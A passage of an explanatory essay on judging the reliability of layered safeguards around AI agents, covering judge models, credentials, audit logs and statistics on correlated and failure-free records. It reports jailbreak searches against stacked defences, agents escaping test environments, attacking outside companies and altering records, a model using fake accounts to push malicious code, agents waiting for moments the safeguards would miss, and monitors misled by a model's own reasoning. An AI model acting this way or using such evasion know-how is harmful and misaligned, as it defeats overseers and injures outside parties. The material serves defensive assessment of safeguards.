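Yang calls all five changes reversals, though in the last one the gap only halves. The first is the most striking because the judge drops from most accurate to ordinary. Each time, counting reviews as catches made the judge that requested more reviews look better than it was.

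Whether a review counts as a miss or a catch can also change which safeguards a company would buy. If reviews count as misses, the four judges together missed 19 harmful actions, while the rules paired with a single judge missed 7 to 14, depending on the judge. If reviews count as catches, the four judges missed 5 and the pairs missed 2 to 10.

Neither rule suits every purpose, because a review prevents harm only if the action is held until the reviewer decides and the decision is correct. Either way, a review isn't a "clear" report, so it counts as an alarm in the likelihood ratios above.

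In practice the result will fall between the two columns. If reviewers wrongly approve a fraction $h$ of the harmful actions that reach them, the OpenAI judge and its reviewers together miss

$$1.4\%+8.4\%\times h.$$

If reviewers wrongly approve 1 in 5 of the actions they should block, the miss rate is about 3 per cent. That fraction probably rises with the number of reviews, because tired reviewers approve more. A judge that sent every action to a human would miss nothing if every referral counted as a catch, but the reviewers would then have to make every decision.

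### Seven defences around one model

Yang's harmful actions came from fixed lists, so nobody was adapting them to get past the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied deliberate attacks, although on chat models rather than agents. They put seven defences around Vicuna-7B, a small open model:

- two filters that look for unusual text
- a guard model that classifies requests and answers
- two probes that read the model's internal activity at different depths
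- an added instruction that encourages refusals
- a method that tries several altered copies of a request and follows the majority response

An automated search then looked for wordings that would get harmful answers to 100 forbidden requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people run together three separate questions about such a stack:

1. If an attacker works on each defence separately, do the same forbidden requests succeed against both?
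2. If two defences receive exactly the same input, do both let it through?
3. If an attacker works on the whole assembled stack, how often does the attack succeed?

When the search attacked the defences separately, success against one defence was a good predictor of success against another. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same search against the model with no defence had an average correlation of 0.62, based on three estimates that differed by up to 0.09. The most correlated pair of defences exceeded this average by only 0.026. No pair was therefore clearly more correlated than the attack alone would produce, and the results are not strong evidence that the defences share weaknesses.

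This *null correlation* exists because some forbidden requests are much easier to get answered than others. Controlling for that removed 71 per cent of the average correlation between defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that the defences are still not independent. They argue that the correlation doesn't come from a similarity between two particular mechanisms, so it gives a designer little help in choosing which one to replace. The cause makes no difference to someone weighing two clear reports, because if both defences fail on the same easy requests, the joint miss rate is just as high as if they shared a bug.

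When every defence was tested on the same 800 attack prompts, some results were perfectly correlated simply because one text filter and one probe blocked none of the prompts. Their results therefore matched each other and the results with no defence. Two more defences blocked at most 30 of the 800. All the filters and probes had thresholds meant to block about 1 per cent of ordinary requests, and at those settings the attack got past them.

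A safeguard can also block many prompts and still add little protection. With a second model, Llama-2-7B, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly the same number of harmful answers got through as with no defence, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

The combined defences were weaker than separate tests had suggested. With the guard model excluded, 47 per cent of requests succeeded against every one of the six remaining defences when the search attacked them one at a time. When it attacked all six together, 57 per cent succeeded. The best single defence let through 65 per cent, so combining the six helped, but by less than half as much as the separate tests implied. The researchers also combined defences into four pairs, which did no better than the stronger defence in each pair alone.

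The assembled stack also refused more harmless requests, rejecting 83 per cent of a test set, compared with 60 per cent for the seven defences between them when tested separately. The numerator of the likelihood ratio for a clear report, which is the probability that a harmless request passes, would then be 0.17 rather than nearly 1, so even a low miss rate would give weaker evidence than the $1/P$ limit suggests.

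The guard model provided nearly all the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74 to 3 per cent. But a different kind of search, using about a thirtieth of the computation, succeeded against it 19 per cent of the time. The largest likelihood ratio the guard's clearance could provide therefore fell from about 33 to about 5 with no change to the guard, so a miss rate measured against one attacker is a poor guide to the miss rate against another.

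Vicuna and Llama-2 both date from 2023, and current models are much harder to attack, so the percentages are unlikely to apply to current ones. Good defences will probably still be difficult to measure, because researchers can estimate how often two safeguards fail together only if those safeguards sometimes fail. Llama-2 refuses more readily than Vicuna, and so few attacks on it succeeded that the null correlation varied between 0.17 and 0.50, and the comparison of pairs became useless.

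### Reviewers, credentials and adapting attackers

Neither study included human reviewers, whose misses could be related to those of the judge in Yang's study. For example, if the judge passes its explanation to a reviewer, a persuasive mistake in it might convince the reviewer too.

Neither tested a gate like the read-only credential. Yang's rules match text, so they can miss a dangerous action in ordinary wording. A credential refuses the write whatever the wording. Its misses may therefore be even less related to a judge's, but it can also fail, for example through a wrong permission or a second route to the data. The limit of 80 for the rules and Opus therefore isn't an estimate for the credential and a judge.

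The studies also do not establish how well agent safeguards work against an attacker who studies all of them and adapts. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that attacks fooled AI monitors into approving the same fraudulent payments when the monitors read the same source of evidence, and that adding a rule engine helped. For agents that run commands or maintain databases, rules and judges might look nearly independent on a fixed list of actions but still miss the same few actions that an attacker would search for.

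The company can estimate its joint miss rate from its tests with planted changes. If it plants 300 and its two checks never both miss the same one, it can be 95 per cent confident that the joint miss rate is below about 1 per cent, at least for changes like the planted ones. That would support a likelihood ratio of roughly 100. Smaller tests support much lower ratios. In one of Yang's collections, no rule-judge pair missed any of the 129 harmful actions together, but the joint miss rate could still be over 2 per cent.

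The company can also find some shared errors in real runs without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of statements in which exactly one is true. The company could ask two judges, in separate queries, whether a run changed a customer record and whether it changed none. If both judges answer yes to both questions, they must both have accepted the same false statement. The method gives only a minimum, because two judges that consistently give the same wrong answer never contradict themselves. In the researchers' tests, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could prove it for at least 11 per cent.

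## What one success can show about the safeguards

Planted tests take work, so a company may prefer to learn from real events. When the database refuses a deletion, the judge model flags the attempt and the log records it, the event may not have seriously tested all three safeguards, even though they all worked.

### Which safeguards had to act

On a night with no reported problems, the operator rule is the only safeguard that might have been tested. The agent may have considered deleting some records and decided against it because of the rule, or it may never have considered deleting them. The morning reports would be the same either way.

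On the blocked night, the agent issued a deletion command, so the rule was tested and failed to stop the agent. The credential was also tested, and it blocked the deletion. The judge and the log only had to detect a refused command, which is easier than detecting the completed deletion the company needs them to catch. The transcript probably contained the database's error message, which would draw the judge's attention to the command, whereas a successful deletion produces no error. A database can also record refused commands and completed writes under separate settings, so an entry for the refusal doesn't prove that the log would have recorded a completed deletion.

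The earlier likelihood ratio of 5.8 in favour of reliable safeguards over poor ones is $(0.9/0.5)^3$, which assumes that all three safeguards were fully tested. If only the credential was really tested, the ratio is 1.8.

When safeguards act in sequence, the first to stop an action keeps the later ones from being tested. Suppose the company moves its judge in front of the database, so that the judge rules on each command before it runs. A deletion that the judge blocks never reaches the database. The incident report might state that both barriers held, but it would read the same if somebody had given the agent write access by mistake.

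A missing barrier can go unnoticed when nothing tests it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Whenever a model stayed inside the simulated network, the run would have looked the same whether or not the network was isolated.

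### From one success to three thousand

Suppose the staff know nothing about a safeguard and treat every success rate $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If it succeeds on all of its first $n$ demands, the probability that it succeeds on the next is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

One success therefore raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply this formula to software development methods that have always succeeded. Since most methods have few past cases, they conclude that the next product has a significant chance of falling short.

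A second calculation needs no starting belief. The probability that a safeguard with miss rate $m$ has no misses in $n$ independent demands is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $m$ gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate, which is about $3/n$ unless $n$ is small.

| Demands without a miss | Chance of success on the next demand | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
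| 1 | 67% | 95% |
| 10 | 92% | 26% |
| 30 | 97% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 99.97% | 0.1% |

A single success excludes only miss rates above 95 per cent. That is still useful, because some of the worst faults make a safeguard miss everything. For example, a judge that flags a real deletion attempt can't have been receiving transcripts from an empty test system that night.

Showing that a miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands. If the agent attempts a forbidden change on 1 night in 100, the company would wait about 820 years for that many. Most of its evidence about reliability will therefore have to come from planted attempts.

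The order of the safeguards affects how quickly each one builds a record. Suppose the agent attempts 100 deletions, the judge blocks 90 of them, and the credential stops the other 10. Nothing got past both, so the bound on their joint miss rate is about 3 per cent. But the credential has faced only 10 attempts, so its own miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent. Those 10 attempts are also unusual because the judge missed them. They are the right sample for estimating how often both safeguards fail, but a poor guide to how the credential would perform without the judge.

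### Failure-free records

Littlewood and Strigini also examined systems that run continuously. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and they represented complete ignorance of that rate by a particular starting distribution. After a failure-free period $t_0$, the probability of getting through a further period $t$ without failure is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t$ equal to $t_0$ gives 1/2, so a year without failures justifies only even odds on another such year. Littlewood and Strigini note that an observer with no other evidence would need to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to reach even odds of surviving a billion hours. Anyone who claims such reliability after a shorter test is relying mostly on what they believed beforehand.

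That makes it important to state prior beliefs cautiously. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts can rarely describe a complete probability distribution for a failure rate. An expert may be able to give one point on it, such as 90 per cent confidence that the judge misses fewer than 1 attempt in 10. Bishop and colleagues then find the most pessimistic distribution that fits this statement.

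Before any tests, the worst case is a 90 per cent chance that the judge misses exactly 1 attempt in 10 and a 10 per cent chance that it misses every attempt. The probability of a miss on the next demand is then

$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times1=0.19.$$

One success rules out a judge that misses everything. The worst-case chance of a miss on the next demand, recalculated with Bishop and colleagues' formula, is then 12.4 per cent. Ten successes reduce it to 10.3 per cent. More successes bring it closer to 10 per cent but never below, because the expert did not say how probable the lower miss rates are.

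The figure can fall towards zero if the expert starts by giving some probability to the safeguard having no relevant faults. With enough successes, even a small initial probability grows towards certainty. That starting belief is reasonable for a short list of database permissions, but hardly for a judge model.

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing software, adds that the software must not change. It describes these conditions as so strict that, for most software, a record of past use can't support this kind of claim. The database company would also have trouble meeting them, because a new version of the judge model can have a very different miss rate, as Yang found with Sonnet. A record from an older version may therefore not apply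 to the current safeguard.

Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how hard it is to notice every failure. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

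This is much better evidence than the first search, but finding four out of four known incidents is statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as 53 per cent. Masking is also a problem, because Claude reviewed only the 2 per cent of transcripts that the first stage flagged, so it could not catch an incident among the rest.

### Why joint success can't establish independence

Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 attempt in 10. The table compares the possible outcomes of an attempt when the safeguards miss independently and when they always miss the same attempts.

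| Result of one demand | Independent misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 81% | 90% |
| Exactly one misses | 18% | 0% |
| Both miss | 1% | 10% |

Two safeguards that each work 90% of the time will both work on 90% of occasions if they always fail together, but on only 81% if they fail independently, because independent failures are spread over more occasions. One joint success therefore slightly favours shared failure over independence, by a ratio of 90 to 81, or 1.11. Ten joint successes in a row favour it by 2.9, and twenty by 8.2.

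In practice, nobody knows the individual miss rates exactly, and a long run of joint successes might just mean that both safeguards are better than expected. Two safeguards that miss the same 10 per cent of attempts both hold 90 per cent of the time. So do two independent safeguards that each miss 5.1 per cent, but these both miss only 0.26 per cent of attempts. No number of joint successes could distinguish the two pairs, although the first lets through 38 times as many harmful actions as the second.

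Partial failures, in which one safeguard catches what another misses, help show whether the safeguards fail independently. If the log records a deletion attempt that the judge missed, the two safeguards don't have identical misses. One such event doesn't prove independence, but it is far better evidence on the question than a month of agreement. A company that archives only the incidents in which everything worked, or only those that caused damage, would lose this evidence.

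Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about separately developed versions of a program. Measuring the dependence between versions from their operation would take about as much failure data as measuring the reliability of the whole system directly, and for very reliable systems that data doesn't exist. Even if the versions in past projects showed little dependence, those in the next project might show more.

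One response is to assume a minimum rate of shared failure that no success record can lower. The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's method adds such a rate, $C$, to their bound for a complicated channel and a simple one, which gives

$$C+(1-C)\,P_AP_B,$$

where $P_AP_B$ is the original bound. The chapter's example sets $C$ at 1 in 100,000, the lowest value that Britain's nuclear industry lets anyone claim. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are both 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000, and shared failures account for nine-tenths of it. Another thousand successes for either channel would barely change the result.

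### Two readings of a near miss

A blocked deletion is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The staff could treat it as evidence of resilience, because the credential worked, or of vulnerability, because the agent tried to delete customer records and only the credential stopped it.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights hot gas eroded the rings, but the shuttles returned safely. In one case the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring would fail only when cut to a depth of one radius, so some at NASA claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman rejected this in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the official report on the loss of Challenger. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion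 meant that something was happening that the engineers didn't understand. Feynman compared the earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

People often find a success reassuring even when it depended on luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to assess a spacecraft project manager who had skipped some checks under time pressure. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a design flaw ruined it, and in a third the same flaw appeared but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, even though the escape had revealed the flaw.

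In another of their experiments, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a probable sandstorm. All were told that a severe storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of those who didn't. Some increase would have been reasonable if the earlier escapes had made participants doubt the 40 per cent figure, but both groups still gave the risk as 40 per cent. The near misses seem to have made that risk feel more acceptable. Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened.

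For the database, both readings can be right. Suppose the staff think the agent is equally likely to be one that attempts a deletion on 1 night in 100 or one that does so on 1 night in 10,000. They also think the credential is equally likely to be a good one, which fails to block 1 attempt in 10, or a poor one, which fails to block half. They would then expect a successful deletion about once in 660 nights.

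After a blocked attempt, the staff's estimate of the credential's miss rate falls from 30 to 24 per cent. But the more dangerous agent is now 100 times as likely as the safer one, so they should expect a successful deletion about once in 420 nights, which is more often than they expected before. If they had already known that the agent attempts a deletion on 1 night in 100, they would have learned only about the credential, and the expected damage would have fallen by about a fifth.

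The NRC's accident sequence precursor programme assesses how close a near miss came to disaster. Analysts take the failures as given and calculate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged. For equipment that worked, they use the normal failure rates and don't lower them because it worked on that occasion. An event counts as a precursor if this conditional probability, or the increase in risk from a fault that persisted for some time, is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

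For the blocked deletion, the method takes the agent's attempt as given and estimates how likely the credential was to miss it. With the usual figures, that probability is 1 in 10. If the staff find that a recording fault had also disabled the judge and the log, the chance that the attempt would have caused undetected damage rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The company should worry much more about an incident with this fault than one without it, even though both ended harmlessly.

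METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an example of the cautious reading in its *Update on Security at METR*. In May 2026, outsiders tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. The consequences of this and an earlier theft of an access key were limited, but METR (2026) treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

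### When the agent can't do the harm

A record without damage may reflect the agent's limits more than the quality of its safeguards. If an agent can't hide a write from the judge, a weak judge will have the same clean record as a strong one. The likelihood ratio for "the judge is reliable" is then 1, however long the record.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered this explanation in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (aims that conflict with what their developers want). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out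 misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it didn't directly test the safeguards.

If a good record is explained by the agent's limited capability, it may not be relevant to a more capable agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might be better at covert action than Anthropic believes. The database company should therefore restart its count of successful demands when it upgrades the agent, even if every safeguard stays the same.

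Planted attempts can help separate the two explanations. If staff write a harmful script that is harder to detect than anything the current agent can produce, and the judge still catches it, the agent's limits can't explain the success.

### When the agent chooses its moments

A capable agent with harmful aims might wait for an occasion when it expects to succeed. Suppose an unsafe agent makes a forbidden attempt on a fraction $a$ of nights, and a safe one never does. Suppose also that the safeguards would reveal every attempt. The likelihood ratio in favour of the safe agent after $n$ clean nights is

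$$\frac{1}{(1-a)^n}.$$

If the unsafe agent acts on a random 1 night in 100, a clean year gives a likelihood ratio of 39, which is substantial evidence of safety. If it waits for an opportunity that arises on 1 night in 10,000, the ratio is only 1.04. If it acts only when the safeguards would miss the attempt, even the nights when it acts look clean, and the ratio is exactly 1. The safeguards' record is then weak evidence too, because such an agent would not choose the attempts that they stop.

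Tests can create opportunities that would otherwise be rare, but an agent that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In one evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code.

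Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so the results do little to settle the question. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is similarly hard to tell whether training merely taught models to game published alignment benchmarks.

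The 43 runs also show how weak the evidence from one clean result can be, even without any strategy. Nothing went wrong in 34 of them, so a single run would have had a 79 per cent chance of showing no problem. At that rate, ten independent runs would all be clean about 10 per cent of the time.

The database company would learn most from tests that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary work. For example, the staff could give the agent a realistic copy of the database with what looks like an unmonitored route to the records, while a separate system records its actions. If the agent leaves the route alone, that is better evidence than another night without an incident, but it is still weak evidence if the agent can recognise the copy.

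### Do correlations matter against an opponent?

One objection to measuring joint failures on a fixed list of actions is that an attacker, or an AI system working against its overseers, can search for an action that every safeguard misses.

The objection is correct about what such measurements can guarantee. If two safeguards each miss 1 possible attack in 10 and their misses are unrelated, 1 attack in 100 still gets past both. An opponent that can rehearse against copies of the safeguards needs about 100 tries on average to find one, compared with about 10 if both safeguards missed the same attacks. Independence therefore makes the search ten times longer, but either search is easy for software. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack on a whole stack of defences likewise succeeded more often than expected from attacks on the separate defences.

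Independence between safeguards helps more when the opponent can't make repeated attempts. Suppose the company shuts the agent down after its first failed attempt. The agent then gets one try, which succeeds 1 per cent of the time if the safeguards' misses are unrelated and 10 per cent of the time if they are identical. Correlation also matters for accidents, because an agent that mistakes old customer records for duplicates has no reason to choose a command that both safeguards miss.

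The company can make rehearsal harder by keeping the agent from querying the judge or reading its instructions. That may not be enough if the agent and the judge run on the same base model, because the agent could predict the judge's verdict by working out what verdict it would give.

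## What an audit log can corroborate

For a record of the night, the company's judge model reads the agent's transcript and the staff search the database's audit log. How much the log adds to the credential's protection depends on how an event becomes an entry and how that entry reaches the person who reads it.

### From the event to the reader

Suppose the agent deletes 200 customers' loyalty points one night. The administrator had left that table off the list of protected records, so the database allowed the command. The staff can learn of this from the log only if some software observes the deletion and writes an entry, the entry survives until morning with the relevant details, and somebody reads and understands it. At any of these steps, the log can repeat the error in the database's permission check instead of exposing it.

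The logging software might record the database's decision on each command or the change to the stored data. A log of decisions would show no refusals that night, as one would expect when the permissions are wrong, while a log of changed rows would show 200 deletions. The program that writes the entry might also copy the gate's description of the event. If it labels every permitted command "routine maintenance", the entry will seem to confirm that nothing went wrong.

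Logging every operation takes a lot of computing resources, so administrators choose which tables to log. If they copy the list from the credential's settings, any table missing from those settings, such as the loyalty points table, will also be missing from the log. If one account can alter both the permissions and the log, anyone who misuses that account can make the two agree.

A reader who knows that the agent has read-only access may decide that the 200 deletions in the log must be from somebody else's clean-up job. That reader is using the gate's report to interpret the log, so the log can no longer provide evidence against the gate.

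The table compares three places where the company could keep a log.

| Who writes the log | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | The commands the agent issued, and often its reasons | Anything the agent omits or misreports, and the effects of scripts it started |
| The gate | Every request the gate allowed or refused | Requests that took another route, and the harm done by requests it wrongly allowed |
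| The database, as it stores data | Every row that changed, whatever the gate decided | Refused attempts, copying of records, and the loss of the whole database along with the log |

The database's log of changed rows is the best of the three for the claim that no customer record changed. It can't support the claim that the agent attempted nothing, because a refused command changes no rows. The company needs the gate's log for that claim. In the example, the database enforces the credential and keeps the log, so the staff should find out whether the log's entries describe decisions or changes.

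### Protecting entries from later changes

An *append-only* log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. This protection is itself an architectural gate, and an administrator who can switch it off can rewrite the log.

A *hash chain* makes rewriting detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. Alongside each entry $e_i$, the log stores the code

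$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,e_i),$$

which depends on the entry and on the previous code. Each code therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and somebody deletes number 400. The codes on the later entries no longer fit. But anyone who controls the log can recompute those 600 codes in a fraction of a second and produce a valid chain. The chain helps only if somebody else holds a copy of a recent code. If the company sends the latest code to an outside service at six every morning, a rewritten chain won't match the copy. An agent that deletes records at ten past three and rewrites the log before six would still escape detection, so the company should send copies often.

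A hash chain doesn't make the entries true. If faulty software writes "no rows changed" after a deletion, the chain preserves the false entry. It also can't reveal that the software failed to write an entry. In the earlier example, the log omitted 5 changes in 100. Suppose somebody had erased one of those five entries and the software had never written the other four. A chain with outside copies would expose the erasure, but four changes would still be missing, so the highest possible likelihood ratio for a clear log would rise only from 20 to 25.

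Agents sometimes tamper with records. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents altered some records within their reach, but that the investigators did not see them alter the source of the transcripts.

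### When "no entry" means "no event"

On most mornings, the absence of an entry reassures the staff. That absence is evidence that nothing happened only if the log would otherwise have contained an entry. As with the other checks, the likelihood ratio can't exceed one divided by the miss rate, which here is the share of changes that leave no entry for the staff to find.

The company could have a separate program change a dummy customer record at a random time each night. If the change didn't appear in the log, staff would know that logging had failed. If it did, they would know that logging worked at that moment for that route, but not whether the log records deletions made through the infrastructure provider.

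While testing judge models, Yang requested one version of Anthropic's Opus for 112 batches of actions, but a different version answered 50 of them. Fourteen of these substitutions left some trace in the transcripts. The other 36 were visible only in a log field that records which model gave each answer. Someone who read only the transcripts would have missed 72 per cent of the substitutions, so a transcript with no trace of substitution is at most 1.4 times as likely when the requested version answered as when a different one did.

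The substitutions were also uneven, affecting 79 per cent of the harmful actions in the collection of unfamiliar cloud and deployment tasks but only 32 per cent of those in the collection that Yang had used to tune the rules. The older verdicts from the OpenAI judge lack the field that would reveal a substitution, so they can't show whether any occurred. Even where the field exists, the provider supplies it, so it would be wrong if the provider mislabelled its models.

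### A test environment that wasn't sealed

In the Anthropic incidents mentioned earlier, a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated test environment to the internet, and several sources seemed to confirm the same false claim. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and find hidden text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside testing company that built the environment, knew about the misconfiguration.

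OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, which prompted Anthropic's first review of its own tests. The review found three incidents across six of 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three months.

In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the exercise's fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious code in a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the sixth, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

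The table lists some signs that might have reassured Anthropic, and checks that would not have relied on the same assumptions.

| Reassuring sign | What it depended on | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access | The belief that the environment was sealed | Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the run |
| The target company was fictional | A search by Irregular that missed a real domain | Looking up the name again before every run |
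| Claude's reasoning described its targets as part of the exercise | Partly what the prompt had told it | Comparing the addresses it contacted with a list of the simulated machines |
| No outside organisation complained | The victims' ability to notice an attack, and two of the three had not | Monitoring traffic leaving the test environment |

The first and third signs were not independent, because the prompt influenced what Claude wrote. The prompt described the environment but contained no operator rule against using the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to write boundaries as instructions instead of descriptions.

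Irregular's other customers could not independently confirm that its test environment was sound. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the scenario with the real domain name affected several of them. According to CyberScoop, Irregular's tests included unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If two rival developers run the same faulty environment and neither reports a problem, their silence is weak evidence that it works properly.

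Someone who didn't share the false belief could have noticed the problem much sooner. The registry's own security systems removed the malicious code in less than an hour, although they had no information about the exercise.

### Accurate records and mistaken readers

The transcripts contained detailed evidence of the attacks, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts afterwards. If it had read a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, it would have had a 53 per cent chance of missing all six that contained attacks.

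Searching for hacking would not have helped much, because the models were supposed to hack. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity in such exercises. It also says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A connection to a public internet address would have been much stronger evidence, since a sealed environment should have no such connections.

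Anthropic's first review also depended on the company's beliefs about which runs could have reached the internet, and it left out the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. That incident happened in January, about three months before the earliest one in the July report. The first review could not have found it, so the lack of a January incident in its findings was not evidence that none had occurred.

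A transcript is better evidence of what a model did than of what it believed. In July Anthropic wrote, based on its models' written reasoning, that they had mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation. In September it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own accounts.

Researchers edited the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious code, to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model's actions hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when they read the results of individual commands without the preceding transcript.

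The model's account could also mislead an AI monitor. Anthropic tested the Mythos 5 transcript on a monitor that reviews records after the event. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when the transcript included the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent without it.

Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss things. For the incident in which an internal research model broke into a company's application, the monitor found nothing wrong in the commands and their results. It would probably have caught that incident only because the model realised it had caused harm and wrote about it. The database company could run its judge both with and without the agent's explanations and investigate if either run raises an alarm. That would produce more false alarms, but the judge would be less likely to miss a deletion because the agent had explained it away.

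A correct alarm doesn't help if the people who receive it misinterpret it. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

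### Two companies' records of one attack

The OpenAI incident records also contain an example of strong corroboration. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems. Four days later, while investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

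The two companies had kept their records separately, so the records would be very unlikely to match on the credentials, the server and the account unless they described the same attack. But two logs that both show "clear" could easily agree because both missed the event.

The database company could get similar evidence by comparing its log with the infrastructure provider's. If both logs contain a deletion with the same time, account and number of rows, separate errors are unlikely to explain the match. Both entries could still contain the same error if one was copied from the other.

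### What auditors count as independent evidence

Financial auditors often have to decide how far a company's records support its managers' claims. Audits of companies listed in the United States follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on evidence, *AS 1105*. Under it, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence only from inside it, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable than evidence they get through others. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, and asking employees whether a control works is never enough by itself.

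ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, takes a similar approach. The edition published by New Zealand's accounting standards body (XRB, 2026) defines the quality of evidence as its relevance and reliability. The IAASB, which sets the international standards, has proposed stronger requirements for assessing both in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, which is open for comment until 15 December 2026.

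An outside document, such as a bank statement, is less independent evidence if the client downloads it and forwards it to the auditor, because the client could change the figures. A new paragraph of AS 1105 therefore requires auditors to understand how the client received and handled such information, and to test either whether the client changed it or the controls that would prevent changes. The requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). By the same reasoning, the database staff should fetch the infrastructure provider's log themselves instead of relying on an export that the agent prepared.

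An independent reviewer can also depend on a source that isn't independent. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. METR's agreement for investigating the four incidents gives it access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information, so METR will be able to check Anthropic's account against other evidence.

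AS 1105 also separates two claims about a set of accounts. *Occurrence* means that the recorded transactions happened, and *completeness* means that the accounts include every transaction they should. An auditor can test occurrence by picking entries and looking for the matching invoices. Checking existing entries can't reveal a missing one, so to test completeness the auditor has to start with the invoices and look for the matching entries.

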